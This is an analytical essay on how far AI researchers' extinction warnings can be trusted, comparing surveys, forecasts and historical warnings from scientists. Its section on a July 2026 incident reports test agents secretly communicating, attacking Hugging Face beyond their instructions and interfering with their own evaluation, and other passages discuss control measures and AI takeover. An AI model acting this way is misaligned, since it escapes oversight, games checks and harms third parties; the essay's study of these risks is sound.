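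The best estimate is that about half of published AI researchers think there is at least a 10% chance that AI will eventually cause extinction or something as bad. Because not everyone surveyed replies, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from a quarter to two-thirds. About a quarter of those who reply put the chance at 25% or higher, and somewhere between 3% and 12% worry about such outcomes more than anything else. Much of the profession therefore agrees with Coxon and Hubinger that AI could kill everyone, but far fewer researchers agree that it could happen within a few years, or that this risk matters more than anything else about AI.

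### Experts and the public

AI researchers are much more optimistic about AI than other people. The Pew Research Center compared 1,013 AI experts with the American public in a 2025 report. O'Donovan and colleagues compared their international sample with a 2023 British government survey, and cite work by Luye Bao and colleagues on 2,352 AI scientists.

| View of AI | AI researchers or experts | Public |
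|---|---|---|
| It will have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years (Pew) | 56% | 17% |
| Its benefits outweigh or balance its risks (UCL; British public) | 87% | 57% |
| Its risks outweigh its benefits (UCL; British public) | 9% | 28% |
| It could not have a positive impact on people's lives (UCL; British public) | Under 1% | 36% |
| It carries both high risks and high benefits (Bao and colleagues) | 41% | 21% |

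Researchers and the public agree much more about harms. Researchers and the British public chose the same top three from a list: disinformation, the use of people's data without consent, and cybercrime. The public's fourth choice was worse customer service, while researchers' was less contact between people. UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025) also reports that researchers thought it more important for society to debate the risks than the benefits. In Pew's study, both experts and the public wanted more regulation.

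Many AI researchers are optimistic about AI and also fear it. In the 2023 round of the AI Impacts survey, 68% of respondents thought that human-level AI was more likely to turn out well than badly, but nearly half of that group gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. Bao and colleagues found that researchers were about twice as likely as the public to see both great dangers and great benefits in AI.

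The public also seems more worried than experts about extinction itself. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports that in a YouGov survey of 1,770 American adults in October 2025, almost a year before Coxon resigned, 53% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity. A researcher who gives a 10% chance would hardly call it "somewhat likely", so the median expert is calmer than the average American. Portfolio reports that on a panel comparing the two groups, the public expected less progress than the experts in 71% of the forecasts, so higher expectations of the technology don't explain the public's greater fear.

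AI researchers as a whole resemble the makers of products that caused earlier panics more than the headlines suggest, because they think better of their product than the public does. They are unusual in that about half of them also give it a one-in-ten chance of ending civilisation. Nobody surveyed the staff of EC Comics during the 1954 panic over horror comics, but it is hard to imagine that half of them thought comics could do comparable harm.

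## What the builders of a technology can foresee

A researcher who sees a 10% chance that AI will cause human extinction is making several predictions at once. AI systems would have to become far more capable than they are now, act against their instructions, get past their safeguards, and do so much damage that society could not recover. An engineer at OpenAI or Anthropic knows a great deal about some of these things but little more than a well-read layperson about others.

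### Four predictions in one

| Step | Who knows most about it | What an insider can add |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems become very capable | Staff of frontier labs, who see models months before release | A lot about the next model or two, much less about models ten years off |
| The systems act against instructions | Safety researchers at the labs, and outside testers such as METR | A lot about present systems |
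| Safeguards fail | The labs, for their own test environments; security staff at banks, hospitals and power companies, for almost everything else | Something about the labs' own defences |
| Society cannot recover | Epidemiologists, emergency planners, soldiers, historians of disaster | Almost nothing |

Suppose an insider puts the chance of very capable systems at 80%, and then gives a 50% chance to each of three later steps, assuming the ones before it have happened. Multiplying the four figures gives 10%. A sceptic might accept the first two figures and put each of the last two at 10%, which gives 0.4%. They agree about everything an AI lab is in a good position to measure, yet the insider's estimate of the danger is 25 times the sceptic's. The numbers are invented, but they show how people can argue about AI models when they actually disagree about power stations and governments.

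### Whether the last steps are a matter for engineers

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept that AI will probably keep getting more capable indefinitely. They distinguish capability from power, by which they mean the ability to change one's surroundings, and argue that a capable system becomes dangerous only if it gains power. People who fear superintelligence tend to assume it would do so, and they concentrate on giving it harmless goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would focus on preventing it from gaining power.

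One of Narayanan and Kapoor's examples is phishing, which uses emails to trick people into giving up passwords. A request for a persuasive email looks the same whether it comes from a marketer or a thief, so training a model to refuse won't achieve much. Email filters, browser warnings and staff training work better, and they have improved over decades of use against human criminals. They expect similar defences to help against an AI with bad goals of its own. They also doubt that anyone would put such an AI in charge of anything important. If a robot sent to get paperclips "as quickly as possible" broke traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would switch it off and redesign it long before they let it run a factory.

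If they are right, the experts on the last two steps are the people who defend networks, regulate banks and inspect aircraft, and people don't learn that work by training language models.

Lazar, Howard and Narayanan made a more political version of the argument in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), published the same day as the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction. They thought a "rogue human" could use AI to do any given harm much sooner than a rogue machine could. History suggested to them that the greatest risks come from people who control a technology and use it to gather wealth and power. In their view, the executives who signed the statement were well placed to do that, and wanted to "profit from bringing the people fire, and be trusted as the firefighters".

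They also supposed that most signatories thought runaway AI was a long way off. That was a reasonable guess in May 2023, but Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger now talk about the next decade, so this part of the argument looks dated. The part about people holds up better, but it changes the source of the danger without making it smaller, since a dictator or a terrorist with a very capable AI might also do damage that society couldn't recover from.

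The best-known reply is *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the AI Futures Project, the non-profit that Daniel Kokotajlo runs. It argues that AI will start improving itself within two to ten years, and that this will make it so capable that estimates of what it "can't possibly do" stop being useful. Slow adoption of new software by hospitals and courts wouldn't prevent that outcome, the paper argues, because the improvement would happen inside the AI labs, which face little regulation and use their own newest models straight away.

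Kokotajlo and his colleagues think control measures are invaluable for early systems but would fail against later ones. A good password and a spam filter will protect most people from ordinary criminals, but an intelligence agency facing a hostile state also has to worry that its own employees are secretly working for the other side, and password rules can't address that. They think a hostile superintelligence would be more like the hostile state, so they want to be sure in advance that a superintelligence won't be hostile.

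They also think Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the most careful users and ignored the most reckless. Their example is Grok, the chatbot on Musk's social network X, which called itself "MechaHitler" after an update in 2025. The company took it down briefly and put it back, and millions of people kept asking it for facts.

The two sides would probably agree about safeguards if they agreed about how capable AI will become and how fast. Narayanan and Kapoor make a strong case for their defences against systems that are no more capable than people working with AI, but nobody has any experience of defending a bank against something far cleverer than its security staff. The builders do know something about the pace and extent of AI progress that the rest of us don't. Narayanan and Kapoor expected the automation of AI research to increase gradually. Amodei says it has already made progress drastically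 faster since the summer of 2026, and an outsider with access to the company's records could check that claim.

Even a gradual increase may not be much comfort. Kokotajlo and his colleagues don't predict a sudden jump either, but they point out that a continuous slope can still be dangerously steep, like the face of Mount Everest.

The argument for relying on institutions has gaps too, and its proponents don't claim that the institutions are ready. *AI as Normal Technology* leaves out military AI. A later essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, concedes that governments have so far been reluctant to invest in resilience, meaning the ability to absorb shocks and recover.

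### How AI researchers' forecasts turned out

AI researchers have been forecasting the first step for seventy years, and many of the dates they predicted have passed. The organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which gave the field its name, hoped that ten men could make significant progress towards machine intelligence in two months. In 1965 Herbert Simon, who had helped write one of the first AI programs, predicted in *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years, but in 1985 no machine could drive a car across a town or clean a kitchen.

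Geoffrey Hinton made a narrower forecast in 2016, when he told an audience in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists because software would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Ten years later, demand for radiologists is still high. Steve Lohr reported in the *New York Times* in 2025 that the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, employed 55% more of them than when Hinton spoke. Hinton told Lohr that he had spoken too broadly, since he had meant only image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

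Hinton has a point, because software did become good at reading many kinds of scan. But radiologists also advise other doctors, talk to patients and take responsibility for mistakes, and hospitals change slowly. Hinton was a leading expert on neural networks but knew much less about hospitals, and his forecast was wrong mostly about hospitals. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect a builder's forecast to fail in roughly this way.

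Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, collected 95 dated predictions of human-level AI made since 1950 and compared the experts' with everyone else's. The two groups' predictions looked almost identical. About a third of the experts' predictions, and slightly more of the others', put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away. That distance is convenient for forecasters because it makes their work sound relevant and leaves little chance that anyone will prove them wrong during their careers.

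The comparison was wrong because Armstrong and Sotala had misread a column in their own spreadsheet, as Grace (2016) found in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*. The column recorded how each person had arrived at a prediction, but they took it to show who was an expert. The entry "expert authority" seems to have meant that the prediction rested on an expert's unexplained judgment. As a result, I. J. Good, Ray Kurzweil and others appeared on both sides of the comparison. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had made the error, and Armstrong sorted the predictions again by who had made them.

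| Who made the prediction | Expected human-level AI in 10 to 25 years | Expected it more than 75 years away |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on general AI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

The corrected figures suggest the opposite of the original finding, that expertise does go with different predictions, though Armstrong warned that the data were very sparse. People trying to build general AI expected it soonest, other AI researchers were more cautious, and commentators in general were the most doubtful. Today's frontier lab staff most resemble the first group. They may expect general AI soon because they understand it better, but people who think it is near are also more likely to spend a career on it, and the table can't separate these two explanations.

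Another argument in the same paper doesn't depend on the spreadsheet. Psychologists who study expert judgment have found that experts do well on problems that recur often and give quick feedback, and badly on unique problems where feedback comes late or never. A weather forecaster finds out the next morning whether it rained. Simon had to wait twenty years, and nobody would be alive to learn that a forecast of human extinction was right. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2014) examined several well-known predictions and found that experts were generally overconfident and that explicit models did better than expert judgment.

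By this reasoning, builders deserve the most trust when they forecast results they will soon see, such as the next model's test scores, and the least when they predict what a superintelligence would do in 2040.

### When experts expected too little

Simon and Hinton both expected too much too soon, but recent evidence on AI researchers' forecasts points the other way. The Forecasting Research Institute, an American group that studies how well people predict the future, runs a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders and policy researchers who answer new questions every month. It puts many of the same questions to superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate forecasts on many subjects.

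*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that, when the panel began, the vast majority of its forecasts fell far short of what the heads of AI labs were saying about imminent superintelligence. This gap does not necessarily mean that the lab heads were exaggerating. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reported that recent results on benchmarks, the standard tests of AI models, suggested that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

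*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that both experts and superforecasters expected AI to have a bigger impact by 2040 when they answered in April and May 2026 than they had nine months earlier. They rated impact on a ten-point scale on which credit cards score 7 and the rise of human beings scores 10.

This counts in favour of people inside the labs, because the lab leaders' higher expectations turned out closer to the test results than the panel's, and most of the panel were experts too. But good test results don't always mean that AI can do the job. Narayanan and Kapoor note that GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the American bar exam, and argue that this is very little evidence of whether it can practise law. Hinton's error and the panel's are therefore compatible, since a forecaster can expect too much from AI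 in hospitals and too little from it in exams. People who work at AI labs spend much more time looking at how AI does in exams than at how it does in hospitals.

### Experts against superforecasters

Between June and October 2022, shortly before the release of ChatGPT, the institute held a forecasting tournament on the risks facing humanity. The 169 participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. They worked in teams and could earn money for accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. In *The Extinction Tournament*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander explains that the two groups' forecasts were supposed to converge as the experts shared their knowledge and the superforecasters their skill at prediction, but in most areas they didn't.

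| Outcome by 2100 | Median expert | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| AI kills more than a tenth of humanity | 12% | 2.1% |
| AI causes human extinction | 3% | 0.38% |

The first row comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. The AI figures are those of the AI specialists and come from Digital Watch's *Why are superforecasters more optimistic than experts on the AI apocalypse?* The groups differed by more percentage points on AI than on any other risk, and hardly anyone changed their mind.

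There are reasons to discount both columns. The experts included people who had chosen to work on AI risk, presumably because it worried them. The organisers also gave participants a list of seven earlier estimates, four of which were exactly 5%, and this may have pulled some answers towards that figure. Superforecasters usually start from how often something has happened before. This works well for elections and wars but less well for human extinction, which has never happened and which nobody would survive to record.

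The groups' accuracy on easier questions doesn't show whom to believe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the experts and the superforecasters had done about equally well overall on the 38 short-term questions resolved by the middle of 2025. Even if one group had done better, three years of forecasts would be weak evidence about 2100.

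In spring 2026 the institute's panel also forecast when artificial general intelligence would arrive, meaning AI that outperforms even very good professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming it arrives this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster said 2047. The superforecasters, generalists who were much calmer about extinction in 2022, now expect very capable AI slightly sooner than the specialists do. If they are still calmer about extinction, most of the difference must come from their views on what happens after such AI arrives, such as whether it would turn on people and whether people could stop it.

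Narayanan and Kapoor would reject all such percentages. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published by AI as Normal Technology, they call the estimates speculation dressed up in numbers. An insurer can work out the chance of a car crash from past crashes, and a poker player can work out the odds from the deck, but a forecaster of AI extinction has neither past cases nor a precise model. Kokotajlo and his colleagues reply that this is nearly as true of nuclear war. On the forecasting site Metaculus, a quarter of forecasters put the chance of nuclear war before 2050 at 16% or less, and another quarter put it at 40% or more. Governments rightly prepare for nuclear war despite this uncertainty.

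### The attack on Hugging Face

An incident in July 2026 tested whether insiders can foresee misbehaviour. OpenAI was evaluating the hacking skills of agents, AI programs that carry out tasks on their own. Between 11 and 13 July, a group of them broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI believed it had isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to find out how the evaluation scored them, and less to steal the answers.

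People had predicted this kind of fault. In 1960 Norbert Wiener worried about a machine that wins on points and loses everything else, and researchers have collected small examples for years. Narayanan and Kapoor mention a program that was supposed to race a boat in a video game but learned to go in circles, hitting the same targets for points without finishing. They expected agents like that to be more useless than dangerous in the real world, which the July attack makes harder to believe.

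Predicting a kind of fault is much easier than predicting a particular incident. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, but according to OpenAI's own report, the company didn't find that its agents were probably responsible until 20 July. The builders had complete access to the agents and still learned about the attack after the victim did. Developers have missed simpler things too. When Microsoft released its Bing chatbot in 2023, the company evidently hadn't expected conversations to last more than a few turns, and in longer ones the chatbot, which called itself Sydney, behaved erratically.

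Sceptics can fairly object that the test invited the attack. OpenAI had told the agents to hack, was scoring them on it, and had not sealed the test environment properly. A program that hacks under those conditions might behave well when asked to tidy a spreadsheet, so the attack is poor evidence that ordinary AI models are plotting against their users. But the agents went beyond their instructions, and NDTV's *AI Swarm Could Take Over Internet In 6 To 12 Months* reports that they also tried to interfere with the system that was evaluating them. The test environment was also a safeguard, and probably the one that AI engineers were best qualified to build.

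The attack is more reassuring about the last step. Amodei acknowledged that nobody was harmed, and Hugging Face had made the break-in public before OpenAI knew where it came from. This illustrates Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that the main defences are outside the AI companies. Amodei's forecast is about how well those defences would cope with a more capable swarm.

### A forecast with a date

On 12 September 2026, *Anthropic CEO calls for immediate slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported Amodei's warning about a takeover of the internet. The six to twelve months he gave therefore end between 12 March and 12 September 2027. Most of the insiders' warnings are about the end of the decade or later, so this is one of the few that people can check soon.

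Anyone checking Amodei's forecast will have to be careful about what he claimed. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could 'take over the entire Internet'*, described the danger as coming within half a year, which is the early end of Amodei's range. Amodei also wrote only of his "worry" that a swarm "could be capable of" a takeover, and did not predict that one would happen. If the internet is working normally on 13 September 2027, that won't show he was wrong, because a swarm could be capable of a takeover without one having happened.

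A fairer test would be for outside evaluators, before the deadline, to release the best available agents into a sealed copy of a large and varied network with real defenders, then measure how many machines the agents captured and whether they could keep them. METR already has employee-level access at Anthropic and would be an obvious choice to help run the experiment. If the agents captured only old, badly protected computers, Amodei's forecast would look premature, as Simon's did. If they took most of the network and the defenders couldn't remove them, Amodei would have been right, even if nothing similar had happened outside the laboratory.

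Amodei based his forecast on the present rate of progress, so a slowdown would make it harder to judge. Companies that had held back their models could say they had prevented the disaster, and the claim would be hard to disprove.

The forecast also requires two kinds of knowledge. Amodei is very well placed to predict how much better Anthropic's agents will be at hacking in a year. But whether they could take over the entire internet depends just as much on the millions of people who maintain its servers, routers and cables, and on how fast they can make repairs. The people who run those networks may be better judges of that part of his claim than he is.

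## How earlier warnings from scientists and engineers turned out

The poor record of panics over comics, films and games is weak evidence against an alarm that engineers raise about their own work. Scientists and engineers have raised such alarms before, and this section covers eight of the best-known cases. In most of them, the people who gave the warning had helped to build the technology or had wanted to.

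### Two warnings about weapons

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, worked out the idea of a nuclear chain reaction in London in 1933. His most famous warning came in 1939, when he drafted the letter in which Albert Einstein told President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb. The letter helped start the American effort to build one. By the spring of 1945, Germany was close to defeat, and Szilard was trying to stop the United States from using the bomb he had helped to make.

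In June 1945 Leo Szilard and six colleagues at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory, led by the Nobel laureate James Franck, sent the government the Franck Report. They argued that the United States could not keep its lead for long, because physicists everywhere knew the basic science and other countries might catch up in only three or four years. They also warned that a surprise attack on Japan would start an arms race and spoil the chance of an agreement to control the bomb. They wanted to demonstrate it first in a desert or on a barren island. Four senior scientists on the project, including J. Robert Oppenheimer, advised that no demonstration they could think of was likely to end the war. Szilard then collected about seventy signatures on a petition to President Truman, who did not see it before the bombing of Hiroshima.

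None of these men had shares to protect or sell. They risked their standing and their security clearances. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, already disliked Szilard and had wanted to intern him as an enemy alien in 1942.

The report's forecast of an arms race was right. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, a little over four years after the report, and by the mid-1980s it and the United States together held more than 60,000 warheads. Nobody can say whether a demonstration would have prevented the arms race. The general nuclear war that people came to fear has not happened.

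James Lewis argues in *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, an essay for the Washington think tank CSIS, that fear of AI is the latest in a series of panics that all proved wrong, such as those over famine, overpopulation and peak oil. He makes an exception for nuclear weapons, which he thinks are the only technology ever built that could cause an existential catastrophe. The people who built them helped raise that alarm. Most of the alarms he calls false came from writers and campaigners, although the idea of peak oil goes back to a geologist at Shell.

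In 1985 David Parnas, a software engineer who had advised the US Navy for years, joined a panel on the computing needs of the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan for a shield against Soviet missiles. He resigned that June, giving up a fee of $1,000 a day, and explained why in eight short essays. The software would have to tell warheads from decoys that nobody had seen before. Nobody could test it realistically short of a nuclear attack, and programmers would have no time to fix it during a battle that might last less than an hour. Since large programs always contain errors that show up only in use, he thought nobody could ever trust this one.

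Other advisers disagreed and reported that a shield could work if its parts operated fairly independently. The government spent about $30 billion without building it, largely because of the cost and the collapse of the Soviet Union, so Parnas's claim was never tested. A smaller incident supports his reasoning. In February 1991 a Patriot missile battery in Saudi Arabia failed to engage an Iraqi missile that killed 28 American soldiers. The battery had been running for about a hundred hours, a rounding error in its clock had grown to a third of a second, and the corrected software did not arrive until the next day.

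Like Jacob Coxon after him, Parnas was an insider who gave up money and published his reasons. But Coxon fears a machine that will do too much, while Parnas warned that one would do less than its promoters promised, so nobody could accuse him of advertising it.

### Biologists who stopped their own work

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into a species of bacterium that lives in the human gut. Another biologist, Robert Pollack, telephoned to object, and Berg postponed the experiment. In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which is DNA joined from different organisms. The signers included Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had invented the main technique for making it. They were asking to delay their own research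 in a competitive field, and as far as anyone knows, scientists observed the pause.

In February 1975 about 150 people met to discuss the risks of recombinant DNA research at Asilomar, the Californian conference centre where AI researchers also met in 2017. They agreed to resume most of the research, with stricter containment for experiments they thought riskier, and to keep postponing the riskiest. The US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines in 1976 and began to relax them within a few years because no sign of the feared danger had appeared. Laboratories have since done this research on an enormous scale without causing an epidemic.

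James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, soon decided the danger was imaginary and regretted signing. He and others thought they had frightened the public for nothing, and in 1976 the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, temporarily stopped some of the research at Harvard. Berg still defended the meeting decades later because he thought scientists had earned the trust that let them carry on. Both men could be right. The danger seems to have been small, and pausing for some months to find out did little harm. The pause didn't stop Boyer from co-founding the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976.

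Fifty years later, another group of biologists warned against mirror-image bacteria, which they had wanted to make. Many biological molecules can exist in a left-handed and a right-handed form, like a pair of gloves. Natural proteins use left-handed amino acids, and DNA uses right-handed sugars. Chemists can already make some mirror-image molecules, which are useful as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. A few scientists hoped to build a whole bacterium from mirror-image molecules, partly to produce such drugs.

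In December 2024, Adamala, Agashe and 36 colleagues, including two Nobel laureates, argued in *Science* that nobody should build mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in ordinary bacteria (*Confronting risks of mirror life*, 2024). They published a 299-page technical report with the article. Immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shape of their molecules, so they might miss a mirror bacterium. The viruses and amoebae that keep ordinary bacteria in check would probably struggle with it too, and most antibiotics would fail. It might therefore spread like an invasive species and cause fatal infections in people, animals and plants. Kate Adamala, who had worked towards mirror cells herself, told Scientific American that she could list the steps needed to build one and said, "It's not science fiction anymore" (*Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists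 Warn*).

In an article for Think Global Health, two of the authors answered the objection that a designer could make the bacterium depend on a nutrient found only in the laboratory. They accepted that this might make the bacterium safe against accidents, but said it would not make it secure, because someone with moderate training in molecular biology could remove the safeguard. They also wrote that they knew of no scientist who still had the long-term goal of creating mirror life.

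Institutions have responded unusually fast to warnings about mirror life. After a meeting at Asilomar in February 2025, nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a statement against creating it unless future research shows convincingly that it would be safe. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) lists few foreseeable benefits of creating it beyond satisfying curiosity, since chemists could probably make enough mirror molecules without a mirror bacterium. The UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, in *Mirror Life*, calls for international guardrails well before the technology is possible. In January 2026 the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists set its Doomsday Clock at 85 seconds to midnight, the closest ever, partly because of mirror life, according to SBS's *'Existential threat'*. Eugene Rabinowitch, who co-wrote the Franck Report,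 co-founded the Bulletin.

A footnote to a July 2026 US government policy on dangerous biological research prohibits federal funding for creating mirror organisms, as the virologist Wain-Hobson (2026) notes in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*. The penalties include up to five years without federal support, according to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research* (2026).

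Even so, Ireland (2026) reports in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* that preventing mirror life is proving harder than one might think. There is no binding global ban, and most restrictions don't cover privately funded work. Scientists also disagree about where to stop, because the steps towards a mirror bacterium also lead towards better drugs. Some would draw the line at a mirror ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins. Meanwhile, researchers at the University of Minnesota, where Adamala works, reported in 2026 that they had assembled a non-mirror synthetic cell that could copy its genome and divide for a few generations.

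The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, by the hosts of a September 2026 conference in Singapore, acknowledges that nobody could confirm some of the risks without making the organism. Fear of superintelligence has the same problem, but the stakes for the people warning are very different. The biologists gave up an ambition that some of them had pursued for years, but they had no product to withdraw, no shareholders to face, and a safer way to get most of the benefits. Amodei connected the two cases in his January 2026 essay, arguing that a sufficiently powerful AI could considerably shorten the time needed to create a mirror bacterium.

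### The ozone layer

Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, warned about a product that others made. In 1974 they published calculations on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators. Manufacturers liked CFCs because they hardly react with anything. Molina and Rowland realised that this would also let the gases survive long enough to drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light would break them apart. Each chlorine atom released could then destroy many thousands of molecules of ozone, the gas that protects living things from that light.

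DuPont, the largest manufacturer of CFCs, said Molina and Rowland's theory that the chemicals damage the ozone layer was unproven, and promised to stop production if reputable evidence showed harm. Rowland was unwelcome in much of the chemical industry for years. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, but other uses kept growing. In 1985 British scientists reported that springtime ozone over part of Antarctica had fallen by about 40% since the 1970s. Molina and Rowland had not predicted this hole, which depends on reactions on the surface of ice clouds. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which limited CFCs, in 1987. DuPont announced a phase-out the next year, by which time it expected to sell the substitutes. Molina and Rowland shared a Nobel Prize in 1995.

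Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland's 1974 warning that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) would damage the ozone layer is the best example of scientists being right and manufacturers wrong. The damage over Antarctica was worse than the two chemists had expected. The case is a weaker precedent for warnings from AI insiders, because the people who knew the product and earned their income from it denied the danger.

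### Dates, small machines and social media

Early programmers saved memory by storing only the last two digits of a year, so a computer might mistake 2000 for 1900. Bob Bemer, who had helped design the standard code that computers use for text, warned about this in print in 1971. Few people paid attention until the 1990s, when Peter de Jager, a Canadian computer consultant, published an article called "Doomsday 2000" and became the best-known speaker on the subject. He and the many firms that sold repairs earned money from his warnings, so the charge that alarm is a form of advertising fits this case better than the others.

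Common estimates put worldwide spending on Y2K repairs at around $300 billion. On 1 January 2000 power stations kept running and planes kept flying, but there were faults, some of them serious. A ground station that processed images from American spy satellites failed for days. A hospital computer in Sheffield miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, so more than 150 were wrongly told that they had a low risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. Sceptics point out that countries such as Italy and South Korea prepared much less than the United States and had little trouble. One reply is that countries that started late used software other people had already repaired, and another is that they relied less on computers.

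Eric Drexler, an American engineer, popularised the idea of nanotechnology in *Engines of Creation* (1986). He hoped for machines that could build almost anything atom by atom, and founded an institute to promote them. He also warned that self-copying machines might escape and consume living things, a scenario that became known as "grey goo". Bill Joy repeated the warning in his 2000 essay and wanted scientists to give up such research. Drexler knew more than anyone about the proposed machines, but they existed only as designs on paper.

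Governments ignored Joy and spent billions on nanotechnology, nearly all of it on fine particles, coatings and electronics. Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, argued that Drexler's machines could not work because there was no room for the necessary tools and atoms would stick to the tools. In 2004 Drexler and Chris Phoenix wrote that a factory would not need machines that copied themselves in the open, so nobody was likely to release grey goo by accident. Drexler told *Nature* he wished he had never used the phrase "grey goo". It had probably harmed him, because scientists who wanted public money were keen to keep their distance.

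Tristan Harris, who worked on design ethics at Google, circulated a presentation at the company in 2013 about products that compete for people's attention. He later left to campaign against the way social media keeps its users hooked. Sean Parker, Facebook's first president, said in 2017 that its makers had knowingly exploited a weakness in human psychology. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, gave journalists and regulators thousands of the company's internal documents, including research in which some teenage girls said Instagram made them feel worse about their bodies.

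The Daily Beast's *The Social Media Panicmongers Have Pivoted to AI* (2023) concedes that Harris gave up a six-figure salary. It also lists claims he could not support, such as that reading one email makes the liver release glucose and cholesterol, and reports that Haugen predicted 10 million deaths from social media while promoting her book. It is a hostile opinion piece, but it fairly warns that insiders' expertise has limits. Harris knew how designers get people to reopen an app, but he had no special knowledge of physiology.

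Haugen's documents have held up better than her forecasts, and the evidence on harm is still in dispute. Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski found in 2019 that digital technology use accounted for at most 0.4% of the differences in adolescents' wellbeing. In a 2018 experiment, Americans who were paid to leave Facebook for four weeks became slightly happier. Governments have acted anyway, and Australia has barred children under 16 from holding accounts on major platforms since December 2025.

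### Counting the verdicts

| Warning | Who warned | What they had at stake | What people did | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear arms race, 1945 | Szilard, Franck and colleagues, who worked on the bomb | Careers and clearances | The government used the bomb without a demonstration | An arms race within about four years; no nuclear war since | Borne out |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Berg, Cohen, Boyer and others who did the research | Delay to their own work | A pause, then rules that officials later relaxed | No known epidemic | Not borne out |
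| Ozone loss, 1974 | Molina and Rowland, university chemists | Standing with industry | A partial American ban, then a treaty | Severe losses over Antarctica; slow recovery | Borne out |
| Missile-defence software, 1985 | Parnas, an adviser to the programme | A fee of $1,000 a day | Research continued; nobody built the shield | No test of the claim | Averted or unknowable |
| The year 2000 bug | Bemer, de Jager and other computer specialists | Little for Bemer; fees for consultants | Very expensive repairs | Scattered faults | Averted or unknowable |
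| Self-copying nanomachines, 1986 and 2000 | Drexler, who promoted the idea, and Joy | Drexler's reputation | Nothing that Joy asked for | Nobody built one; Drexler played down the danger | Not borne out |
| Social media, from 2013 | Harris, Haugen and other former staff | Salaries; later, fame and book sales | Age limits in some countries | Disputed evidence of harm | Open |
| Mirror bacteria, 2024 | Adamala and 37 others, some of them would-be builders | A long-term ambition | Voluntary restraint; an American funding ban | Nobody has built one | Open |

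Each verdict has two cases, but some of the classifications are arguable. The Franck committee gets credit for forecasting an arms race, but someone who thinks its real warning was about nuclear war would have to classify it as unknowable. The machines Joy feared may still arrive, and a parent who lost a child to an eating disorder will not accept that the verdict on Instagram is open.

| How one scores the disputed cases | Borne out | Not borne out | Averted or unknowable | Open |
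|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Generously: Parnas, the year 2000 and social media were right, the DNA rules averted harm, and nanomachines may still come | 5 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Harshly: the year 2000 and social media were scares, and nuclear war never came | 1 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| As above, but without ozone, whose warners made no CFCs | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Depending on how the same facts are interpreted, the warners were right in all five decided cases or in one. Any success rate calculated from this list therefore deserves little weight and is not a sound basis for estimating the odds on AI.

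The list is also skewed because it contains only warnings that became famous. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller wondered whether an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. Hans Bethe and others calculated that it could not, and the public heard about it only later. Insiders must have raised and settled many such fears among themselves. Including them would increase the number of false alarms from insiders, but it would also show that their colleagues are often good at catching them. There must also be accurate warnings that nobody remembers because an engineer reported a fault and her manager had it repaired.

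### Why a warning that worked is hard to score

If people act on a warning and nothing happens, the warner will say the precautions worked, while the sceptic will say there was never any danger. The outcome can't settle this, because both of them expected it.

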